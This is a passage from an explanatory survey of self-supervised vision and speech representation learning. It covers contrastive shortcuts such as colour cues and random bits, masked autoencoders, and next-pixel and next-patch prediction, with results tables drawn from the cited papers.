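Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, call the two goals alignment and uniformity. An encoder is perfectly aligned if partners always get the same vector. It is perfectly uniform if the vectors of all the data spread evenly over a sphere. They proved that as the number of negatives $M$ grows, the loss minus ln $M$ approaches

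$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^{\top} f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x)^{\top} f(x^-)/\tau}\Big]$$

where $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ are the vectors of two partners, $x^-$ is a random negative, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. All vectors have length 1, so the products are cosine similarities. Perfect alignment, and nothing else, minimises the first term. Perfect uniformity minimises the second, if the encoder can achieve it. Wang and Isola also trained networks on direct measures of alignment and uniformity, without the InfoNCE loss, and got features that were as good or better.

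Neither term depends on what the vectors represent. An encoder that recorded only the main colour of each view could produce all the similarities in the table, since the dog's views are mostly green and the boat's mostly blue.

### Colour as a way to solve the task

When Chen, Kornblith and colleagues used random crops alone, the network could match crops of the same photograph almost perfectly, but its features were poor. They plotted the distribution of pixel brightness in different crops and found that it was nearly the same within a photograph but differed between photographs, which was enough to match the crops. They suspected that networks were using this as a shortcut. To remove it, they randomly distorted the colours of each crop, so that crops of the same photograph no longer shared a distribution.

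Strengthening the colour distortion from one eighth of the standard setting to the full setting improved the contrastive network's features, raising probe accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained on labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. Such a network can't identify a thousand categories from colour alone, so there is less need to remove colour as a cue.

Removing the distortion altogether had a much larger effect. In *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020), Grill, Strub and colleagues trained SimCLR with fewer and fewer alterations and compared it with their own method, BYOL, which uses no negatives. In BYOL, one network learns to predict the vector that a slowly changing copy of itself gives to the other view.

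| Alterations | SimCLR | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 67.9% | 72.5% |
| No colour distortion | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Random crops only | 40.3% | 59.4% |

Grill and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that SimCLR benefits little from more information once it can match views by colour. In BYOL, the copy's vector may hold other information about the picture, which the network still has to predict.

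SimCLR had a second shortcut, which was not in the photographs themselves. The researchers trained on many processors at once, with both views of a photograph on the same processor, and a standard step in the network rescaled each view using averages over the views on that processor. These averages leaked information about which views belonged together, and the network could use it to do better on the task without improving its features. The researchers therefore computed the averages over all the processors instead. Like the colour fringes in the patch task, this cue came from the equipment.

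Training on altered views also removes information that someone may want later. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues added random quarter turns to the training views, then tested whether a small classifier could recover the angle. It was right 67.6% of the time from the encoder's vector but only 25.6% from the projection head's, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. The head had learned to discard whatever differed between two views of the same image. Much of the information is therefore lost in a layer that researchers remove after training. This may be why a probe does more than 10 points better on the vector before the head than on the one after it.

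### Digits, sizes and random bits

Colour in photographs is hard to measure or control, so Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built three sets of images in which they could adjust an easy cue and see how this affected the harder features.

For the first, they printed a handwritten digit in nine fixed places on each ImageNet photograph before making the two views, so both views usually contained the digit as well as the object. They varied the number of different handwritten digits, since a larger set makes it easier to tell photographs apart by their digits. As the set grew, probes classified the digit more accurately and the object much less accurately. A network trained on the object labels kept almost the same accuracy throughout. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head barely changed the trade-off.

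In the second experiment, each image contained two digits on a blank canvas, 112 pixels wide. One digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. Probes then had to name a single digit of the small size:

| Width of the other digit | Trained on labels | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| 40 | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.3% |
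| 50 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| 60 | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 74.5% | 19.8% |
| 80 | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% |

When one digit was three times as wide as the other, SimCLR at the higher temperature had learned almost nothing about the small digits, scoring close to the untrained network's accuracy of about 16.5%. It still classified the large digits correctly about 99% of the time. Accuracy on the small digits drops abruptly as the size difference grows. At a lower temperature the drop still happens, but at a larger size difference.

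Suppression occurs when one object in a picture is easier to match than another. A large digit is probably easier to match than a small one because a random crop is more likely to contain a recognisable part of it. Having several objects in the picture is not enough to cause suppression. When Chen, Luo and Li put eight digits of equal size on the canvas, probes on SimCLR's features still scored about 99%.

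The third experiment measures how little shared information is enough to suppress other features. The program draws a random number for each image, writes it in binary, and adds each binary digit to the image as an extra channel beside red, green and blue. The alterations affect only the colour channels, so both views carry the same number. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 added bits reduced the features to the level of a network that ignores the colour channels. The amount of added information was slightly lower than the number of bits, because two images sometimes drew the same number. Accuracy also collapsed after a few bits on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, and neither larger batches nor other contrastive losses prevented it.

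Batch size helps explain why so few bits suffice. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 images. In a batch of that size, an encoder that records ten random bits can already tell most photographs apart, and the second term of the loss can't fall much further. The batch must roughly double for the loss to reward each extra bit, so 30 bits would take more than a billion images.

Random bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a vector and reconstructs the image from it. This is probably because the bits don't help reconstruct the rest of the image, so the network still has to record it. But in preliminary tests the bits also harmed BYOL, even though removing colour distortion harms BYOL less than it harms SimCLR.

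Chen, Luo and Li concede that their images are not fully realistic. Photographs don't come with a number that both views share perfectly. However, a timestamp or a hospital's marking on an X-ray would come close if the alterations left it readable in both views.

### Why a low loss does not determine the features

Settings that improve performance on the contrastive task can produce worse features, even when nobody adds a cue. At a temperature of 0.1, SimCLR picked the right partner from 4,096 candidates 87.8% of the time, and a probe on its features reached 64.4% accuracy on ImageNet. At 0.05, it picked the right partner 90.5% of the time, but the probe's accuracy fell to 59.7%. When Chen, Kornblith and colleagues stopped scaling the vectors to length 1, it picked the right partner 92.1% of the time, and the probe's accuracy was 57.0%.

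Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that the contrastive loss alone does not determine which features an encoder learns. For any feature, one encoder reaches the lowest possible loss while suppressing it, and another reaches the same loss while distinguishing it. An encoder suppresses a feature if the distribution of the encoder's output vectors is the same whatever value the feature takes, and distinguishes it if different values lead to vectors in separate regions. The proof assumes that the features of an image are independent, that each is spread evenly over a sphere, and that there are infinitely many negatives.

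To see why, suppose images have only a colour and a shape, and both survive the alterations. An encoder that outputs only the colour gives partners the same vector and spreads the images evenly over the sphere, and so does one that outputs only the shape. Both encoders are perfectly aligned and uniform, so further training can't improve them. Real features are not so evenly spread, so the theorem doesn't show that real encoders reach such solutions. It does show that suppression doesn't always come from stopping training too soon.

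Robinson and colleagues then trained 33 encoders with different settings on images that combine one of ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. The encoders with lower loss were better at recognising colour and worse at recognising shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with digits printed over them, those with lower loss were likewise better at recognising the digits and worse at recognising the objects. These are correlations across training settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the loss, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a lower loss means better features in general.

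One possible remedy is to use harder negatives. If the network matches views by colour, researchers can give it negatives of the same colour. Robinson and colleagues made negatives harder in two ways, by lowering the temperature and by sampling negatives whose vectors lay close to the original's. Probes then predicted shape and texture more accurately but colour less accurately.

They also proved why the trade occurs. Suppose that the original, its partner and all the negatives have the same colour. Uniformity then requires the vectors of red images and those of blue images each to cover the whole sphere evenly, so the two distributions are identical and the encoder suppresses colour. Hard negatives push a network towards new features because encoding the features they share with the original makes the two harder to tell apart.

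To avoid the trade-off, Robinson and colleagues alter the vectors instead of the images. Their method, implicit feature modification, moves the partner's vector away from the original's and moves the negatives' vectors towards it, which weakens whatever feature the network is currently using. This amounts to subtracting a small amount $\varepsilon$ from the partner's similarity and adding it to each negative's. In the example of the dog and the boat, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 changes the similarities to 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and raises the loss from 0.362 to 0.502. Training then uses the average of the ordinary and altered losses, which encourages the network to keep the old feature and also to find others.

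On the artificial images, this improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, it raised probe accuracy from 80.4% to at most 81.1%. On scans of patients with lung disease, it raised the share of variation in one measure of lung function that a linear model could explain from 0.566 to 0.615, though some other measures hardly changed. The gain on photographs may be small because the usual alterations had already dealt with the worst shortcuts. Those alterations were designed for photographs of objects and may suit scans less well.

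### Why training tends to find the simple solution

If the loss permits both good and bad encoders, something else must determine which one training produces. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* that it is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find simpler solutions. They measure simplicity by the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

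Their first theorem on suppression concerns an encoder with too few dimensions to represent every feature. Each image has a class feature, such as whether it shows a dog or a cat, and other features such as the background. Some encoders with the lowest possible loss learn the class, but the one with the smallest norm keeps only the features that vary most between images, up to the number of dimensions available.

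For example, suppose the features have variances of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.64, and the last feature is the class. The theorem adds a constant to this list, with a value of 1. An encoder with four dimensions keeps the constant and the first three features, so no linear probe can recover the class. If the variance of the class rose above 0.8, the class would displace the third feature. Xue and colleagues trained a linear model by gradient descent and found that this switch occurred at the predicted variance.

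The second theorem describes a case where the smallest-norm solution ignores the class, however many dimensions the encoder has. This happens when there are so many irrelevant features that almost every image has its own, and the alterations disturb the class slightly but leave the irrelevant feature intact. The theorem fits the paper's experiments with random bits added to handwritten digits, where a larger encoder helped when there were few added bits but not when there were 15.

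They also tested deep networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with one random bit added. As they widened the network from 4 to 128 units, probe accuracy rose from 11.7% to 38.5%. A wider network would probably do better on ordinary images too, so weaker suppression may not explain all of this gain. The networks in these experiments were small, mostly ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s with at most a few tens of millions of weights.

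The proofs cover only linear models and a variant of the contrastive loss with squared similarities. It is an open question whether gradient descent finds the smallest-norm solution in deep networks. The theorems are best read as an explanation of how training can suppress features even when the loss permits better solutions.

Human labels can cause a similar loss. Xue and colleagues used images from 20 broad categories and trained a network to give similar vectors to images in the same category. They tested whether probes could distinguish the 100 narrower categories within them. Accuracy on the narrow categories rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy on the broad ones never dropped. The network lost the finer distinctions it had learned because training pushed it to give images in the same broad category similar vectors even when their narrow categories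 differed.

### Alterations that destroy a feature some of the time

Researchers call these alterations augmentation. *Feature Dropout* (Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers shift the colours of pictures at random, when they could make a network ignore colour by converting every picture to greyscale. They avoid greyscale because colour is useful for tasks such as identifying birds. This practice conflicts with the common view that augmentation should preserve whatever the downstream task needs and remove everything else.

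Tamkin and colleagues propose that augmentation works by making each feature unreliable. When an easy feature is sometimes missing, the network has to learn others for those occasions, but it still has a reason to learn the easy one. They tested this with a second network that makes small changes to the images so as to raise the contrastive loss, much like the lens of Minderer and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 photographs with digits printed over them, it often drew extra strokes on the digits that made them unreadable. The table gives probe accuracy for SimCLR's standard augmentation and for the learned one:

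| Training images | Photograph, standard | Photograph, learned | Added item, standard | Added item, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 86.2% | 84.5% | – | – |
| With shapes | 76.0% | 79.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| With digits | 58.8% | 69.3% | 86.7% | 94.3% |
| With letters | 74.8% | 71.9% | 94.1% | 96.9% |

With digits, the features improved for both the photograph and the digit, even though the learned augmentation kept destroying the digit. With letters, however, the photograph features got slightly worse. The learned augmentation was also slightly worse on plain photographs. It helps when there is an easy cue that the standard augmentation doesn't alter.

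In ordinary photographs, the background is often such a cue, because both crops of a cow may contain the same meadow. In *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) used a separate network to find the main object and then changed the background. In their most effective version, the partner shows the same object on a new background and one negative shows a different object on the original background, so a network that matches backgrounds picks the wrong view.

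This and simpler background changes raised ImageNet accuracy by about one to two points across three methods, including BYOL. One of the methods gained 4 points when only 1% of the labels were available for later training. The same changes didn't help networks trained with labels or to predict rotation, so the background seems to be a shortcut mainly for tasks that match views. Matched backgrounds are also a form of hard negative, so if Robinson and colleagues' argument holds, they should suppress background information in the features. That suits object recognition, but it could make a probe less accurate at classifying scenes.

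### Texture, and whether the objective or the augmentation causes it

Contrastive training has not removed the texture bias found in networks trained on labels. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared 24 label-trained networks with eight contrastive ones on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a knife with elephant skin. Most of the contrastive networks strongly preferred texture. The three sizes of SimCLR were the least biased of the eight, following texture in 58.3% to 61.2% of their decisions, but the label-trained Inception-V3 was in the same range, at 60.7%.

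Contrastive and label-trained networks also made mistakes on the same images. Their errors overlapped as much between the two groups as within either group, and much more than they overlapped with people's errors. SimCLR was much more accurate than the other contrastive networks on images with certain kinds of distortion, such as random noise and low contrast. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues could not tell whether this came from its objective or from its unusually strong augmentation.

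To separate the effects of augmentation and the contrastive objective on texture preference, Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on labels with SimCLR's augmentation. Its shape bias was 40.4%, compared with 37.0% for SimCLR and 21.9% for an ordinary label-trained network. It also named the shape correctly more often than SimCLR did, 23.1% of the time compared with 17.3%. SimCLR's weaker preference for texture therefore seems to come from its augmentation, with no further contribution from the contrastive objective.

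Different augmentations have opposing effects on texture bias. Random crops increase it, probably because a crop often cuts off an object's outline but leaves its fur or bark intact. A ResNet-50 trained on labels had a shape bias of 19.5% with random crops and 28.4% with central ones. Adding colour distortion to random crops raised the shape bias to 25.8%. SimCLR's task requires crops, so the method compensates for their effect with other augmentations that favour shape.

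"Augmentation matters more than the objective" is thus a fair summary for texture, but it can mislead about contrastive learning as a whole. In supervised training, augmentation changes the images but not the labels, whereas in contrastive learning it also determines which information the two views share, and so which cues can solve the task. Removing colour distortion, for example, leaves the loss formula unchanged but makes the task much easier. Next-token prediction in its usual form offers no such choice, because the text determines what a prefix and its next token have in common.

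## What do networks learn from filling in missing image regions?

A network can also learn from images by predicting missing parts of them. In masked image modelling, the network fills in hidden parts of an image. Researchers also use masked prediction for sound and text. In next-pixel and next-patch prediction, the network predicts each piece of an image from the pieces before it, in a fixed order. Both tasks are closer to next-token prediction than contrastive learning is, because the network has to predict the data itself, which takes more than knowing just enough to tell one image from another. Their weakness is that most pixels have little to do with what an image shows.

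### Hiding three quarters of a picture

The best-known method is the masked autoencoder (MAE), introduced by He, Chen and colleagues (2021) in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. They divide a picture 224 pixels wide into 196 square patches and hide a random 75% of them. The encoder, a vision transformer, receives only the 49 visible patches and turns each into a vector. A smaller network, the decoder, receives these vectors and a placeholder marking the position of each hidden patch, then predicts the hidden patches' pixel values. After training, the researchers discard the decoder and use the encoder on whole pictures.

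The loss is the average squared error on the hidden patches:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \frac{1}{P}\,\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i \rVert^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $P$ the number of pixel values in a patch, $x_i$ the true patch and $\hat{x}_i$ the prediction. Visible patches don't count towards the loss. Including them lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point.

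BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, typically hides only 15% of them. That is enough for text because each word carries a lot of meaning and the surrounding words rarely determine which one is missing. But a network can fill in a small gap in a photograph by extending the colours and lines around it, without recognising anything. When Kaiming He and colleagues raised the share of hidden patches to 75%, the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet rose from 54.6%, the lowest in their comparison, to 73.5%.

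The arrangement of the hidden patches matters too. The researchers compared random hiding with hiding large blocks and with a regular grid that leaves one patch in four visible:

| Hidden patches | Share hidden | Linear probe | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75% | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| Large blocks | 50% | 72.3% | 83.9% |
| Large blocks | 75% | 63.9% | 82.8% |
| Regular grid | 75% | 66.0% | 84.0% |

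Hiding patches in a grid makes the task easier than hiding them at random, because every hidden patch touches a visible one. The network reached a lower loss and produced sharper pictures, but its features were worse. Hiding 75% of the image in large blocks is harder than random hiding, and it also gave worse features. After fine-tuning, that network was barely more accurate than one trained from scratch on the labels, which reached 82.5%. As with jigsaw puzzles, a task of intermediate difficulty worked best.

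MAE depends much less on augmentation than SimCLR does. With no augmentation, a probe still reached 65.7% accuracy. Random crops raised this to 73.5%, but adding colour distortion lowered it to 71.9%. MAE doesn't match views, so it can't use colour to match them, and it has to predict the colours anyway.

### Features that a linear probe misses

Varying the share of hidden patches changed the probe's accuracy by almost 19 points but had much less effect on the fine-tuned network, which did well with anything from 40% to 80% hidden. Much of the useful information in the encoder is apparently in a form that a linear classifier can't use. When He and colleagues retrained only the last of the encoder's 24 blocks of layers, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 81.0%.

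"Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" also compares MAE with MoCo v3, a contrastive method. MoCo v3 did better with a linear probe, but MAE did better when one or more blocks were retrained. On COCO, a standard object detection test, a large MAE network scored 53.3 after fine-tuning, compared with 49.3 for both MoCo v3 and a network trained on labels. Someone who judged the methods by linear probes alone would therefore choose the weaker one for detection.

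Part of the problem is that the last layers before the output specialise in reconstructing pixels. Probe accuracy was 65.5% with a one-block decoder and 73.5% with eight blocks, while fine-tuned accuracy hardly changed. A deeper decoder can handle the pixel reconstruction and leave more general features in the encoder, much as SimCLR's projection head limits how much the training task specialises its encoder.

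### Local detail and whole shapes

*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines how masked and contrastive networks differ internally. It mainly compares MoCo v3 with SimMIM, a masked method with only a shallow output head instead of MAE's decoder. Both used the same type of vision transformer, which updates each patch's vector with a weighted average over all the patches. These weights are called attention.

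In the later layers, the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to was much greater for the contrastive network than for the masked one. The contrastive network's attention covered whole objects, while the masked network's attention stayed mostly on nearby or similar patches. Other contrastive and masked methods, including MAE, differed in the same way.

The contrastive network's wide attention had a cost. In its later layers, almost every patch attended to the same places, usually the outline of the main object. Park and colleagues call this attention collapse and measure it with

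$$\frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}}$$

where $q$ is the patch being updated, $k$ the patch it attends to, $I$ their mutual information and $H$ entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is zero if all patches attend to the same places, because $q$ then gives no information about $k$. It was much lower for the contrastive network in the later layers. Collapse makes the patch vectors of a picture alike, which helps to tell pictures apart but not to tell where things are within a picture.

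To test whether attention range affects accuracy, the researchers limited how far the patches in MoCo could attend. As they narrowed the range, linear probes got worse and fine-tuned networks got better. Masked training differs from contrastive training in the same two ways. This test is stronger evidence than the other comparisons because it changes only the attention range.

The contrastive network also relied more on low frequencies (gradual changes such as large shapes and shading), while the masked network relied more on high frequencies (such as fine textures and narrow edges). Fine-grained noise therefore reduced the masked network's accuracy more. On pictures with altered textures, the contrastive network relied more on shape than a label-trained network did, and the masked network relied more on texture. Fine-tuning only partly closed the gap.

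Augmentation may also contribute to that last difference. Contrastive methods use much stronger augmentation than masked ones, and Hermann and colleagues traced SimCLR's weaker preference for texture to its augmentation. A fair test would train models on both objectives with the same augmentation.

Probes on every layer also showed that the masked network's features were better in the early layers and the contrastive network's in the later ones. In SimMIM, accuracy fell in the last layers, probably because they were acting as a decoder. Since the two methods' strengths lie in different layers, Park and colleagues trained a network on a sum of both losses, weighting the masked loss 0.8 and the contrastive loss 0.2. The combined network classified 68.8% of iNaturalist pictures of plants and animals correctly, compared with 62.1% for masked training and 66.2% for contrastive training. It was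 also the best of the three at labelling the regions of a scene. Its early layers resembled those of a masked network and its later layers those of a contrastive one.

### Why the features for recognition come last

A pixel loss gives more weight to the parts of a picture that vary more, whether or not they help with recognition. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, measured how poorly this weighting suits recognition.

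They used principal component analysis, which describes every picture as a mixture of fixed patterns, ordered by how much their strength varies from picture to picture. In photographs, the first patterns are broad ones such as overall brightness, and the last are fine details. Balestriero and LeCun then trained a small network to classify the photographs of TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, using only some of the patterns. With the first patterns, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, it was right 45% of the time. With the last patterns, which hold only 20% of the variance, it was right 55% of the time. (The two sets overlap, which is why the shares add up to more than 100%.)

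"Uninformative" is too strong for the first set, since guessing would score 0.5%. But a network that reconstructs only the first set removes nine tenths of the squared error and still lacks much of the information it needs to recognise objects.

Training also learns the patterns in that order. The simplest case is a single linear layer that learns by gradient descent to copy its input. If a pattern has variance $\lambda_i$ and the step size is $\eta$, the error on that pattern after $t$ steps is

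$$e_i(t) = (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^t\, e_i(0)$$

With a step size of 0.1, the error halves in about 7 steps for a pattern of variance 1 and in about 693 steps for a pattern of variance 0.01. The variances in natural images fall off exponentially, so the lowest-variance patterns take extremely long to learn. Balestriero and LeCun found that deep autoencoders also learn high-variance patterns first, and that the features most useful for recognition kept improving long after the reconstructions looked good.

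They suggest that this is why MAE trains so slowly. Its probe accuracy was still rising after 1,600 passes through the data, while MoCo v3's levelled off after 300. But MAE's encoder processes only a quarter of each picture per pass, while MoCo v3's contrastive encoder processes two whole views. MAE had therefore processed the equivalent of 400 full copies of each picture in its 1,600 passes, and MoCo v3 had processed 600 in its 300, so the number of passes is weak evidence for the argument.

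The MAE paper tests this more directly by having the decoder predict only the 96 strongest of the 768 patterns in each patch, which lowered probe accuracy from 73.5% to 72.3%. Rescaling the pixels within each patch instead, which strengthens local contrast, raised accuracy from 73.5% to 73.9%. Both results support the view that fine detail is useful, but the effects are much smaller than the gap on TinyImageNet, so masking seems to have already dealt with much of the problem.

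Balestriero and LeCun also showed that reconstruction loss is a poor predictor of how well an encoder separates categories. They trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet categories and added a classification loss to one of each pair. At the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Minimizing reconstruction loss can therefore produce good features but doesn't guarantee them, as Robinson and colleagues' theorem showed for contrastive learning.

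#### Which kinds of noise help

One remedy is to damage the input and have the network restore the original. The benefit depends on the kind of damage. For linear networks, Balestriero and LeCun proved that adding random noise to every pixel makes no difference to later classification, however strong the noise is. Without noise, keeping a pattern of variance $\lambda$ reduces the error by $\lambda$. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, keeping it reduces the error by

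$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda + \sigma^2}$$

This is smaller, but it still rises with $\lambda$, so the patterns stay in the same order, and an encoder with room for ten patterns keeps the same ten.

Masking can change the order in which a network learns features, because predicting hidden pixels from other pixels makes patterns that link distant parts of a picture more useful. The benefit varies with the data. In the linear analysis, masking brought the features useful for reconstruction closer to those useful for classification on CIFAR-100, especially for small encoders. On handwritten Arabic digits, where the two sets already matched well, hiding anything larger than single pixels made the match worse. Backgrounds, finer categories and higher resolution widened the gap between reconstruction and classification. Without knowing the downstream task, researchers can use this analysis to rule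 out noise that never helps, but not to find the best mask.

### Predicting the next pixel

Image GPT, from 2020, is the closest visual counterpart to a language model. In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues shrank each picture to 32 by 32 pixels, reduced its colours to a palette of 512, and laid the pixels out row by row as a sequence of 1,024 tokens. They then trained a transformer of the same design as the language model GPT-2 to predict each pixel from the ones before it, using the next-token loss with the 512 colours as the vocabulary.

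The best features for recognizing objects were in the middle of the network, rather than just before the output, where they usually are in a network trained on labels. On CIFAR-10, a probe on the last layer was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than one on the best layer. Chen, Radford and colleagues suggest that the first half of the network gathers information about the whole picture and the second half uses it to predict the next pixel.

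On ImageNet, they compared probes on image GPT's best layer with published results for other methods. MAE came later, so its row is from He and colleagues:

| Method | Task | Weights (millions) | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Angle of the picture | 86 | 55.4% |
| Image GPT, 32 × 32 | Next pixel | 1,362 | 60.3% |
| Image GPT, 48 × 48 | Next pixel | 1,362 | 65.2% |
| Image GPT, 64 × 64 | Next pixel | 6,801 | 68.7% |
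| SimCLR | Matching views | 24 | 69.3% |
| MAE | Hidden patches | about 300 | 73.5% |
| SimCLR | Matching views | 375 | 76.5% |

Next-pixel prediction clearly teaches a network about objects, but very inefficiently. The largest image GPT needed nearly 300 times as many weights as the small SimCLR network to get almost the same result, and it also trained on 100 million extra web images. Image GPT did better on small pictures, such as those in CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels wide. A probe reached 96.3% on them, compared with 95.3% for SimCLR, which had trained on larger pictures.

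In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained next-pixel models of many sizes and fitted curves to find the best mix of model size and data for each amount of computation. The best mix used over 400 pixels per weight, compared with about 20 tokens per weight for language models. Their explanation is that the word "cat" already stands for an animal with fur and whiskers, while a single pixel could belong to a cat, a car or the sky.

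Their largest run used $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations and reached 46.4% on ImageNet, almost exactly as the curves predicted. The curves imply that a model would need about $10^{24}$ operations to reach 80%. Yan and colleagues put the computation needed for comparable results at $4.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations for MAE and $2.1 \times 10^{20}$ for DINO, a view-matching method related to BYOL. Next-pixel prediction would need two to five thousand times as much. This estimate extends the curves to almost 3,000 times the computation of the largest run, so it could be far off. The researchers expect that much computation to become feasible within five years.

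They also asked whether the settings that give the lowest loss also give the best classification and image completion. According to the curves, a hundredfold increase in computation requires about 7.9 times as much data for the lowest loss, 7.6 times for the best classification and 10.5 times for the best completion of half-hidden pictures. The loss was thus a better guide to the features than to the quality of generated pictures, even though the model is trained to generate pixels.

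Increasing image width from 32 to 64 pixels improved completion a lot but classification only slightly. This may still be consistent with the finding that fine detail matters for recognition. The patterns that hold 90% of the variance probably describe a picture much blurrier than one 32 pixels wide, so the useful detail could be too fine for those patterns but already visible at 32 pixels.

### Predicting the next patch

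Patches are a cheaper unit than pixels. El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models*, trained a family of models called AIM to predict the next patch, with up to 6.5 billion weights and a collection of 2 billion images. They departed from language-model training in two ways:

- A language model's attention covers only earlier tokens, but an image encoder in use has the whole picture available. During training, they therefore let an opening stretch of random length attend freely within itself, and computed the loss only on the patches after it.
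- They put a large prediction head on top of the network and discarded it after training, so that the layers below would specialise less in pixels.

With the network frozen, the largest model classified 84.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly. This figure isn't directly comparable with the table above, because the probe also learned which patches to attend to, and a fifth of the training pictures came from ImageNet. El-Nouby and colleagues say that DINOv2, a successor to DINO, produced the best self-supervised features of the time with a much smaller model. They claim that AIM has the advantage of improving with more weights and data and needing no special tricks to keep training stable.

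In both AIM and image GPT, features improved as loss fell, both during training and from smaller models to larger ones. This is consistent with the autoencoders that had equal losses but very different accuracy, because one of each pair had learned from labels, while the AIM models differed mainly in size and training time. But at the same loss, image GPT's larger models had better features than its smaller ones.

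Newer work has narrowed the gap between predicting content and matching views. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a masked autoencoder harder training tasks and a stronger architecture in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*. The model matched or beat DINOv3, trained at a similar scale, at estimating depth, reconstructing 3D scenes, labelling image regions and controlling robots. Masked training was already strong at tasks like these, which depend on where things are. *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2025) describes a video model that predicts masked frames from earlier ones and keeps the encoder separate from the part that generates the frame. Its features were better for classification than those of earlier generative methods.

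### Does the objective still separate models?

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests whether 25 networks, trained on different tasks, separate objects from their backgrounds, and whether they do so by shape or by texture. For each network, the researchers trained linear probes on ordinary photographs to classify each patch as object or background, then tested the same probes on two kinds of altered picture. In one, random textures or colours filled the object and its background, but the outlines stayed the same. In the other, a background surrounded a random shape. A probe that relies on texture should fail on both.

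The table shows some of the larger networks:

| Network | Training task | Photographs | Textures replaced | Surrounded shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Hidden patches | 98.1% | 94.7% | 93.1% |
| DINOv2 | Matching views | 96.8% | 95.8% | 96.1% |
| DINOv3 | Matching views | 97.4% | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| CLIP | Matching captions | 97.0% | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| DeiT III | Labels | 98.2% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
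| FlexiViT | Labels | 97.3% | 89.5% | 82.7% |
| Position in the picture only | None | 79.8% | 79.8% | 72.1% |

Almost all the networks, including MAE, carried information about shape. The surrounded shapes are a better test than the pictures with replaced textures, because a simple rule that uses the true outlines and chooses by area scored 94.4% on those pictures, about as well as MAE, but only 66.0% on the surrounded shapes.

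Networks trained on labels did worst as a group. They were significantly worse on the replaced textures than both the masked networks and those trained to match captions. The masked networks and the DINO family did not differ significantly on any test. At first sight, this suggests the choice between filling in patches and matching views no longer matters much.

However, the comparison included only eight masked networks and five from the DINO family, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The masked group was also mixed. Two networks had learned to predict CLIP's features instead of pixels, four had been fine-tuned on labels, and only the two MAE networks had learned purely from pixels.

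The large MAE network lost 3.4 points when the textures were replaced, compared with 1.0 for DINOv2 and 0.7 for DINOv3. That fits Park and colleagues' finding that networks trained by masking rely more on texture, but the newer DINO networks also trained on far more pictures, which may explain some of the difference. A network can also represent an object's shape without using it to name the object, as the probes on AlexNet showed. None of the 25 networks was trained to predict the next pixel or patch, so these results don't show whether such networks learn to separate objects by shape.

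## What do speech models learn from predicting sound?

A recording of speech captures both what was said and who said it. Transcription software needs the words and should ignore the voice, while software that checks a caller's identity needs the voice. Researchers can probe the same features for both, to see how changing the pretext task affects each.

Speech is a sequence, like text, but it has no ready-made vocabulary. A program cuts a recording into frames, usually one every 10 or 20 milliseconds, and nothing marks where one speech sound, or phone, ends and the next begins. Most of the experiments below used LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings, each read by one person.

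### Four ways to predict sound

Autoregressive predictive coding (APC) applies the language-model task to sound. Chung, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning*, describe each frame by 80 numbers, which give the strength of the sound in different frequency bands. A network reads the frames in order and predicts the numbers of the frame $n$ steps later. The loss is the total absolute error:

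$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{T-n} |x_{i+n} - y_i|$$

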